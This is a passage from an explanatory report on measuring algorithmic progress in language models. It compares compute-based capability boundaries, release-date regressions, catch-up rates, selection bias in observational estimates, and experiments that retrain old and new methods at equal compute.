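where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute. The boundary starts near $y_0$ and levels off at $y_0 + L$, and the fit requires that it never falls as compute rises. To find the 98% level, the fit penalizes errors unequally. A model above the curve counts about 49 times as much as a model the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up toward the best scores.

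The scores come from post-trained models, but the compute figure leaves out post-training. If fine-tuning raises a model's score, the model therefore moves straight up on the chart.

The researchers divided the leaderboard into four periods to test whether the boundaries last. The first period ran from mid-2022 to June 2024, and the other three were the quarters up to March 2025. They fitted the boundary on each period and checked it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered. The table gives the boundary at $10^{24}$ FLOP, fitted to all periods together, and the result of the test.

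| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at $10^{24}$ FLOP | On the next period's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Moved most |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning about stories | 54% | Stable |
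| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

"Stable" means that the share of new models below the old boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The share can't exceed 100%, so only a share below 96% would fail this criterion. It therefore allows 4% of new models above the boundary, twice as many as intended.

Taking compute into account also improved the predictions less than one might expect. The share of new models below the sigmoid boundary missed its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points across all six benchmarks and three tests, compared with 3.6 for a flat boundary, which ignores compute. A flat boundary can have roughly the right share of models below it while being too high for small models and too low for large ones, so the researchers also used the unequal penalty from the fit, which accounts for how far off each prediction is. By that measure,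 the sigmoid was about 21% better than the flat boundary.

### How much a stable boundary shows

The test isn't sensitive enough to show that methods barely improved on four of the six benchmarks. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve only about 1.3-fold in a quarter, or 0.12 orders of magnitude. At 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, as in the earlier worked example, the boundary would rise by 1.2 points, which could easily go unnoticed.

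Many of the newer models were also built on older base models, so their pretraining methods were not recent. Of the leaderboard entries from early 2025, 197 were versions of Llama 3 8B and 49 were versions of Mistral 7B, which dates from 2023. Among entries whose base model had at least ten versions that quarter, roughly nine in ten used a base that was already common in an earlier period.

The additional evaluations are a better test in this respect because they run to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed, and include new families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Nearly all the best scores still fell below the old boundaries, and the main exceptions were on MATH Level 5. This is decent evidence that, on the other benchmarks, a year of new methods did not greatly raise the scores open-weight developers could get from a given amount of pretraining compute.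 It is weaker evidence that nothing changed, since the new sample is smaller and consists largely of models that were popular on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the boundary as a summary of current practice. They say a new kind of recipe could raise it at the same compute, and that it should then be refitted.

### Where the boundary moved

On MATH Level 5, too many new models beat the old boundary, most clearly in the first of the three tests. In the later evaluations, the boundary rose mainly at the high-compute end, with little improvement among small training runs.

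One explanation is that the new methods work better at larger scale. A constant efficiency gain could produce the same pattern, though, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A constant gain shifts the whole sigmoid left by a fixed distance, which raises scores a lot where the curve is steep but hardly at all where it is nearly flat, as it is for models that solve almost no hard mathematics problems.

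A second analysis replaces compute with parameter count and includes release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, one of the stable benchmarks, it rose from 15% to 52%.

The rise on MMLU-Pro can be consistent with the stable boundary. By the $6ND$ rule, a model of fixed size uses ten times the compute if it trains on ten times as much text. Developers have trained small models on more and more text, so the rise at a fixed size came with a large increase in compute. On mathematics, scores rose at fixed compute as well as at fixed size, so more text can't be the whole explanation. The 54% in the table doesn't describe any particular date, because its fit pools periods in which the boundary was moving.

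Part of the difference between benchmarks seems to come from post-training. On MMLU-Pro, base models were already close to the boundary for post-trained ones, so there was little for better post-training to add. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, base models were far below it. (Why this stage matters so much for some tests is a question for a later section, along with training aimed at particular benchmarks.)

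The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much as the choice of curve. The leaderboard's first version used an older set of six tests. Scores on several of them jumped between the first two periods, and all six had levelled off by the third. By then, extra compute brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU, which covers general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

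They also looked at frontier models with public compute estimates, including closed models. Scores on the hardest GPQA questions rose clearly with compute, while scores on MATH Level 5 and competition-style mathematics showed no pattern. The sample is small and the compute figures are rough, but these results are what one would expect if recent methods mattered more than compute for mathematics.

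A further analysis used principal components, as Ruan and colleagues had done. The first three captured about 95% of the variation in scores, but the boundary rose with pretraining compute only for the first. So even with thousands of models, a compute-only curve describes one broad kind of ability and explains little of how models differ in their particular strengths.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A curve based only on training compute would have wrongly ranked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (February 2025) above its GPT-5 (August 2025). According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less compute in its final training run, including post-training, but it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much compute as the one before.

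Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a much better way to use compute in post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models got 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch gives the example of a model that costs \$200 million to pretrain and \$2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model with the same performance would cost \$20 million to pretrain and \$2 million to post-train. These are round numbers, and the tenfold reduction is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.

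In that illustration, total training compute falls about ninefold. The frontier-only line from the worked example, with its slope of 18 points, would predict a 17-point drop in score, although the score should not change.

GPT-4.5's technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although OpenAI later discontinued the model. More compute with similar methods gave about the expected gain, and GPT-5 did better because its methods had changed. xAI's Grok 4 had a similar problem to GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

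OpenAI has not published compute totals for either model in this comparison, and the estimates for GPT-4.5 disagree. Transformer's account implies less than $10^{27}$ FLOP, since it treats even xAI's claim to a run of that size as dubious. If so, the $4 \times 10^{27}$ that Mertens and colleagues used is at least four times too high.

The other complication is that Epoch AI compares only final training runs. It estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute, which includes experiments, grew from about \$5 billion in 2024 to \$9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. That larger budget also helped produce the better methods.

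### An older family that used less compute

GPT-5 fits the usual expectation that a newer model gets more from its compute, but older models are sometimes more efficient. DeepMind described its Gopher family in 2021, and two open families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, came out in 2023. All three have scores on HellaSwag, a test in which a model reads a short description and picks the most plausible of four endings.

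There are two ways to decide which ending a model has picked, and their scores aren't directly comparable. One takes the ending with the highest total probability, which favours short endings, and the other adjusts for length. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) reports both scores for its models, and the largest model scores 51% without the adjustment and 68% with it. The Gopher scores in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) are adjusted for length. Comparing them with the unadjusted Cerebras-GPT scores makes Gopher look more than ten times as efficient, mostly because of the difference in scoring.

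The table uses length-adjusted scores for both. Gopher's compute is calculated assuming 300 billion training tokens per model. The last column interpolates between Cerebras-GPT models, except for the largest Gopher model in the table, where it extrapolates slightly beyond them.

| Gopher model | HellaSwag score | Gopher's compute (FLOP) | Cerebras-GPT's compute for the same score (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
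| 117 million parameters | 33.5% | $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ | $0.8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 417 million | 44.1% | $7.5 \times 10^{20}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 1.4 billion | 56.7% | $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 7.1 billion | 69.5% | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ |

At the two larger sizes, Gopher needed about half as much compute as Cerebras-GPT. The smallest Gopher model needed more, probably because it trained on over 2,500 tokens per parameter, when about 20 is close to the most efficient ratio. The Cerebras-GPT paper gives only unadjusted scores for Pythia, but by those scores Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, both from 2023, are almost equally efficient. With about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, for instance, both get 45%.

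The 2023 families needed twice as much compute as Gopher. That gap is much smaller than a tenfold one, but it still contradicts the trend. If methods had improved threefold a year for everyone, these families would have needed about a quarter of Gopher's compute, so the trend is off by a factor of about eight for this comparison.

Training data is a likely reason. DeepMind drew Gopher's training data from its own collection of more than two trillion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, credits both scale and the dataset for the model's strong results. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, used the Pile, a public dataset from 2020, so in this respect their methods were older than Gopher's.

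HellaSwag is a single, imperfect benchmark. The 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher model picks the right ending 50% of the time without seeing the description, while guessing would give 25%. A different test could change the size or direction of the gap.

Still, the example shows why release date is a poor measure of a model's methods. The date limits which methods a developer could have known about, but many developers lack the data or expertise to use the best methods of the time, and some choose older ones so that others can reproduce their work. A fit that includes date therefore gives different results depending on whether it covers all models or only the leading ones. Ho and colleagues used only the leading ones when they estimated the rate of algorithmic progress at the capability frontier.

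## Fits that add release date to compute

A time-indexed fit explains capability by training compute and release date together. In the notation of the worked example, it estimates

$$S = a + bx + dt,$$

where $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute, $t$ is the date in years and $d$ is the number of points that models gain each year at fixed compute. Dividing $d$ by $b$ converts the yearly gain into orders of magnitude of compute, which gives the $g$ of the earlier formulas. With 4.8 points a year and 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, $g$ is 0.48, so the compute needed for a given score falls threefold a year.

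Because this rate is a ratio, it is very sensitive to the compute slope. If a fit to the frontier models in the example puts $b$ at 8 instead of 10, a 20% error, the estimated efficiency gain rises from threefold to 5.6-fold. This sensitivity explains much of the disagreement among published estimates.

### From image classifiers to language models

Erdil and Besiroglu made an early fit of this kind for image classifiers. They modelled accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, as the product of two sigmoids, one for effective compute and one for effective data, so a shortage of either holds accuracy down. The compute term was

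$$\text{constant} + 0.159\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.154 \ln(\text{compute}).$$

One year therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by $e^{0.159/0.154}$, or about 2.8. The paper's headline estimate is slightly lower, at 2.5-fold a year. This means the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 25 months (1.4-fold a year) to four months (eightfold). The similar term for data showed no significant trend over time.

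They used Shapley values to divide the credit for past progress. In a nonlinear model, a factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors are changed, and the Shapley value averages that contribution over all possible orders. Between AlexNet, the landmark 2012 classifier, and ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, better methods and more compute each contributed 44% of the improvement, and more data contributed the remaining 12%.

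In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They started from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with its separate terms for parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, and replaced both quantities with effective versions that grow exponentially with the calendar year $Y$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0)}.$$

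Here $Y_0$ is a reference year. An older model would need more parameters and data to reach the same loss as a model from a later year. Since training compute is about $6ND$, effective compute grows at a rate of $\alpha' + \beta'$ when actual compute is fixed.

The outcome was loss on three collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one, the Penn Treebank, mostly from newspapers. The age of these benchmarks is an advantage because researchers had reported scores on them for many years. The team collected over 400 models from about 200 papers and could use 231 of the models, released between 2012 and 2023. For the main analysis they kept at most three models per paper. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit, and chose one that did about as well as the best with fewer parameters.

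The central estimates were 0.06 a year for $\alpha'$ and 0.9 a year for $\beta'$. Their sum, 0.96, corresponds to a 2.6-fold gain a year. In refits on resampled data, the median estimate was that the required compute halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain a year, usually rounded to threefold. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 14.3 to 4.5 months, or gains of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year.

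The split between $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ is much less reliable than the total. Neither yearly trend was statistically significant on its own, and across resampled datasets, higher estimates of one came with lower estimates of the other. So the fit doesn't show whether developers learned to use parameters or data more efficiently, and it doesn't distinguish more efficient use of data from improvements in data quality.

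Extrapolating the yearly rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain from better methods mentioned earlier. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, if it doubled every six months. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Physical compute contributed 6 of those 10.3 orders of magnitude, a little under 60%. In a Shapley analysis of the fitted formula, scale accounts for even more, between 60% and 95% of the improvement in performance.

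The date term picks up anything that changed steadily over the years. For example, newer models can read more preceding text before they predict the next token, which lowers the loss. Rough calculations by Ho and colleagues suggest that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all the progress they measured. One can reasonably count longer contexts as better methods, but then part of the measured gain depends on how researchers ran the tests.

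As a check, they also looked for later models that matched the loss of a well-known older model with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 Nvidia model, fell 1.7-fold a year, compared with 4.1-fold for GPT-2 and 3.3-fold for Gopher. The main estimate falls within this range, although each rate is based on a few models.

The published interval may be too narrow. Anson Ho, a co-author of the 2024 study, later wrote a review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With updated data, the review gives the same central estimate of threefold but an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

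### Capability scores instead of loss

The *Rosetta Stone* study of 2025 replaced loss with a capability score from many benchmarks. Its headline estimate of sixfold a year comes from two steps. After taking the compute slope of 0.168 from the three LLaMA families, Ho and colleagues measured how fast $b$, the quality of methods, rose among models at the capability frontier. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. The rise was 0.297 units a year, so the yearly efficiency gain was

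$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9.$$

The estimate is fivefold using the slope from LLaMA alone, fourfold using LLaMA 2's and 20-fold using LLaMA 3.1's. Including the uncertainty in the trend of $b$ widens the range to between 1-fold, meaning no progress, and 50-fold. Among the models with the highest $b$ at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, methods improved about ninefold a year.

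In an appendix, they ran an ordinary regression of capability on compute and date, and the estimate rose to 20-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40. In that fit, models gain 0.37 units a year at fixed compute. Dividing 0.37 by the natural logarithm of 20 gives an implied compute slope of about 0.12, well below the 0.168 from the model families. The pooled fit without date gave 0.22, so adding date seems to have turned a slope that was too steep into one that was too shallow. Errors in the compute figures would have this effect, as the worked example showed.

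The LLaMA average is uncertain, so this doesn't prove that the regression is wrong. But the regression's interval only reflects scatter around the fitted line, not noise in the compute figures or the possibility that compute and the quality of methods are related in ways that release date doesn't capture.

The same appendix includes two direct checks that do not rely on a compute slope. For the first, Ho and colleagues grouped models into bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide. In each band, they took the first model and every later model that used less compute than any before it, then fitted a line to the logarithm of compute over time. The yearly reductions in compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold across ten overlapping bands, with a median of about tenfold.

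The other check held compute fixed to within a factor of about 1.4 either way and measured how fast the best capability rose. The median rise was around 0.4 units a year, which at a slope of 0.168 is an 11-fold annual efficiency gain, close to the result for fixed capability.

Both checks are noisy because they use so few models. The researchers point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that monthly change would imply that compute efficiency grows by a factor of $5^{12}$, or over 200 million, in a year.

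The sixfold estimate also assumes the same rate at every scale. The fixed-compute check covers budgets from about $10^{23}$ to $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but its estimates are too noisy to show whether the rate changes with scale. The highest and lowest, 1.6 and 0.1 units a year, come from budgets only a factor of three apart.

### How fast others catch up

A related measure is catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls once some developer has reached that level. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, estimates this rate at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

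The method resembles the check with capability bands. Scher set thresholds every five points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope across thresholds is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. The higher figure, 57-fold, is a weighted average of the slopes in orders of magnitude (1.76 per year), with weights that Scher chose by judgment.

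One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes it easy for later models to match them with less. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause.

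The weighted average also depends heavily on one threshold. The slope at 45 points is about 30,000-fold a year, extrapolated from less than seven months of models. Dropping that threshold reduces the average to about 25-fold, so the median is the better guide. Grok 3 was the first model in this group, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet joined it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Without Grok 3, the slope is still above 1,000-fold a year, so the short period is a bigger problem than any one model.

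Selecting record-low models also makes errors in the compute estimates matter more. If ten equally efficient models reach the same score and their compute estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the lowest estimate will on average be about a third of the true figure. The record would then seem to fall almost threefold without any progress. Scher checked and corrected some of the most influential figures, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

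Some of the measured gain also requires more compute when the model answers questions. Scher compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and a smaller reasoning model from the Qwen3 series. The newer model came out seven and a half months later, used about an eleventh of the training compute and scored higher, but it produced about seven times as many tokens to complete the index. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks.

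The critic still agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up, and predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall 13-fold in the year from September 2025. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on a leading model's outputs and know that the result is possible. These advantages affect how soon a dangerous capability will spread to developers with less compute, but they don't help the leader in the same way, because it has no better model to copy. A 16-fold catch-up rate therefore doesn't mean that a leading developer's next model will get 16 times as much from each FLOP as last year's. It is also consistent with a threefold rate for pretraining loss, which leaves out post-training and mostly covers earlier years.

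### Developers choose their compute

All the regressions on date treat methods as improving on a common schedule. But some developers are ahead of others at any given time, and developers know a good deal about how well their methods work before they decide how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this biases the estimates even when the fit includes date.

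Let $e$ be the number of orders of magnitude by which a developer's methods are ahead of the average for the date, or behind it if $e$ is negative. The score is then

$$S = a + b(x + gt + e).$$

The fit has no data on $e$. If developers with better methods also use more compute than others at the same date, the fit gives compute the credit for both. Let $c$ be the covariance of $x$ and $e$, $V$ the variance in compute that date doesn't explain, and $h$ the yearly growth of compute in orders of magnitude. In a large sample, the estimates approach

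$$\hat{b} = b\left(1 + \frac{c}{V}\right), \qquad \hat{g} = g - (g + h)\frac{c}{V + c}.$$

Whitfill derives these results for training data, but the algebra is the same for compute. A positive $c$ makes the compute slope too steep and the rate of progress too low, and a negative $c$ does the opposite.

In the broader pool of the worked example, $V$ is 1, $g$ is 0.48 and $h$ is 0.60. Suppose the quality of methods varies between developers by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, and its correlation with compute at a given date is 0.5. Then $c$ is 0.15, the estimated slope is 11.5 instead of 10, and the estimated rate is 2.2-fold a year instead of threefold. With a correlation of −0.5, the slope is 8.5 and the rate is 4.7-fold a year. If compute at each date varied by only half an order of magnitude, the rates for correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 would be 1.7-fold and 8.8-fold a year, respectively.

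In every case, $\hat{b}(h + \hat{g})$ is still 10.8 points a year. The fit gets the total yearly improvement right but divides it wrongly between compute and algorithmic progress, so a close match to the frontier trend can't reveal the bias. A larger sample wouldn't help either.

Whitfill gives arguments for both signs of $c$. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make $c$ positive. But $c$ could be negative if a company with better methods can lead the market with a modest training run, while a weaker rival has to spend more to compete. Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B look like examples of the weaker rival's strategy.

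To roughly gauge the size of the bias, Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year. The fit returned 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These results depend on how much he let methods differ between developers, so he advises against taking the exact values too seriously.

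He also offers a rough correction from outside evidence. Experiments that keep methods fixed put $\beta$, the exponent on training data in the loss formula, at about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The rate of progress is the yearly trend divided by this exponent, so the fit could overstate the continuous growth rate by a factor of about nine. Correcting for this would reduce a 2.5-fold yearly gain in data efficiency to a gain of about 10%.

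In the review for Epoch AI, Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal." The general argument seems right, but a ninefold correction is hard to believe. Selection alone could shrink the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04 only if developers with ten times as much data as usual for the date used methods about eight times less data-efficient than usual. Selection that strong would also have inflated the yearly trend, which the rough correction does not adjust. Correcting both would imply that methods got worse over time, unless datasets in the sample grew by less than about 12% a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training datasets have grown 2.5-fold a year on average.

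Something else probably explains much of the gap between the exponents. Whitfill calls the correction a first pass and says the two results could differ for many other reasons. In the 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues suggest that the range of their data is responsible. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents predict similar slopes.

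The two-step method in the *Rosetta Stone* study is less exposed to selection bias because it takes the compute slope from models that share a recipe, but that slope depends on twelve models from one company. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or finding something that changed developers' compute for reasons unrelated to their methods, possibly an unexpected chip shortage.

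### Shared progress and developers' own methods

Another partial remedy is to give each developer its own term. Mertens and colleagues did this for the 809 models in their study, with the log-odds of the MMLU-Pro score as the outcome:

$$\text{log-odds} = \text{constant} + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{remainder}.$$

The period term is the same for all developers, so it measures shared progress. The developer term captures lasting differences between companies, which the researchers call "secret sauce." The remainder is specific to each model. Dividing any of these terms by the compute slope $\beta_c$ converts it into orders of magnitude of compute.

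Between the first period, from late 2022 to September 2023, and the last, from July 2024 to March 2025, the shared term rose by 0.69. With a slope of 0.79, this implies a 7.5-fold efficiency gain. The midpoints of the periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the average gain is about 3.5-fold per year. However, the whole gain appears between the first and middle periods, and the estimate is no higher in the last.

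The result also depends heavily on which models are in the fit. The table converts the coefficients for four samples into efficiency gains. The last two rows split the major developers' models at their median training compute.

| Models in the fit | Rise in log-odds per tenfold compute | Shared gain, first to last period |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| 122 from major developers | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
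| 61 smaller ones from major developers | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
| 61 larger ones from major developers | 0.47 | 51-fold |

Methods seem to improve faster when the compute slope is shallower. Only the gains in the first and last rows are statistically distinguishable from no progress. Shared progress may have been faster for large models, but a fit with 61 models, some with guessed compute figures, can't establish that.

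Developers differ widely in how much they get from their compute. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Microsoft's figure is probably too high, since the compute totals for its Phi models are incomplete. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about tenfold, but it is so uncertain that the data are also compatible with no advantage.

These estimates bear on the sign of Whitfill's bias. Every major developer is more efficient than the small ones, which generally use less compute. This suggests a positive correlation between compute and the quality of methods. Among the major developers, those with larger models seem somewhat less efficient, but this relationship is not statistically significant. The sign of the bias could therefore differ between a broad sample and a sample of leading companies.

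Developer terms remove only the differences between developers that stay constant throughout the study. After accounting for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If companies use their most promising recipes for their largest training runs, the estimated compute slope is still too steep.

The fit attributes most of the performance of frontier models to compute, with shares of 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Between these two models, compute added 2.9 to the log-odds, shared progress added 0.7, and the change of developer added 0.3. These factors don't account for the remaining change of −1.3, which arises mostly because Llama 2 70B did unusually well for a Meta model of its size and date. GPT-4.5's log-odds were only about 0.5 below what the fit predicts for an OpenAI model of its size and date,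 and a compute estimate four times too high would be enough to explain that gap.

Differences between developers also affect catch-up rates. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing. Among the major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and the switch from Google to Nvidia contributed about equally to that fall. With small developers included, the compute required fell close to 8,000-fold. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, the two declines average about sixfold and 60-fold a year, so the choice of developers alone can change a catch-up rate by a factor of ten.

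### Comparing the estimates

Policy documents mostly still use the older estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an efficiency gain of two- to sixfold a year and cites a 2024 study. That range matches the interval Ho and colleagues found for pretraining loss up to 2023, so it provides little information about reasoning models or catch-up.

In the review for Epoch AI, Ho now guesses that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He also describes a simpler comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but does much better on MMLU. Comparing the gap in their scores with the effect of compute among older GPT models implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

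Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that existing estimates still disagreed by an order of magnitude in October 2026. He pooled four of them into a central rate of 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. His rate is lower than Ho's partly because it describes how fast the compute needed to run a model falls. He used the estimates for training mainly as a check.

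The table lists the main estimates, including the one that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker derived from time horizons. The rate is the yearly factor by which the required training compute falls. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, except for the direct check and the catch-up estimate, where they show the spread across capability levels.

| Study | Years of the models | Outcome | Quantity estimated | Yearly rate |
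|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | ImageNet accuracy | Average trend with date | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss | Average trend with date | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, two steps | Up to 2025 | Combined capability score | Trend at the capability frontier | 6-fold (1 to 50 across families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, regression | Up to 2025 | Combined capability score | Average trend with date | 20-fold (7 to 40) |
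| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct check | Up to 2025 | Combined capability score | Least compute for a given capability | 10-fold (2 to 400) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Time horizon | Growth left after subtracting compute | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | Least compute for a given score | 16-fold median, 57-fold weighted (2 to 30,000) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro | Progress shared by all developers | About 3.5-fold |

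## Experiments that retrain old and new methods at equal compute

Developers rarely use outdated methods in large training runs, so researchers who rely on observational data have to infer what an old method would have achieved with more compute. In an experiment, they can measure this directly by training one model with the old method and one with the new, using the same compute, and comparing their performance. Because the researchers choose the compute, it can't be correlated with the quality of the methods, and release dates and developers don't affect the comparison.

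Few researchers can afford to repeat a frontier training run with obsolete methods, so these experiments use much smaller models. Their results apply to large models only if the gains from newer methods don't change with compute.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early example from image recognition, measured how much training compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier. The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the right label was among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs. Hernandez and Brown, both OpenAI researchers, retrained most of the designs from public code. They calculated each model's training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images it had processed when it first matched AlexNet.

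EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute. The required compute had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown about 1.7-fold a year. Most of the saving came from faster learning. EfficientNet-b0 needed 1/22 as many passes through the training images as AlexNet, and each pass took half as much compute.

The 44-fold figure depends on the exact accuracy target. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and the other 28 added 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Training settings had a larger effect. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) smoothly instead of in sudden steps often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

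The yearly rate of improvement varied less than the total gain, at least for images. At the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier from 2015, the required compute fell tenfold over about four years, halving every 17 months. Translation improved much faster, with a 61-fold gain over three years at one level of quality and a ninefold gain in a single year at a higher one, according to OpenAI's summary of the study.

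Hernandez and Brown also made an early estimate of effective compute. They multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. The 25-fold gain was measured by training classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy, so the estimate is right only if better methods help just as much in vastly larger runs. They called the estimate speculative and thought 25 was more likely too low than too high.

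### Testing one component at a time

The 2024 fit by Ho and colleagues implies that language-model methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If so, experiments should be able to identify the improvements responsible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, reports a search for them.

They started with a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Nearly all current language models use this design, which processes all the tokens in a passage at once. They replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, retuned the learning rate, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest value every version could reach.

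| Change | What the component does | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Applies a nonlinear function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| Normalizing before instead of after each step | Keeps the numbers in the network at a stable size | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67 |
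| Different learning-rate schedules | Change the size of the adjustments over time | Under 1.05 |

All of these gains are below twofold, and they don't multiply when combined. The researchers built a "Retro Transformer" with older versions of the four components in the table other than the optimizer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times.

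They found a similar shortfall when they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold advantage, but they measured only a 7.9-fold one. This second result is not independent evidence, because both predictions include the same four components and are too high by the same factor of about 2.7.

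This is probably because designers choose components to work together. Gundlach and colleagues compare an old component in a modern model to a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original. If so, testing one component at a time overstates its contribution. The size of this effect is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across several model sizes, while individual training runs give a combined gain of 2.7 from the four components, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

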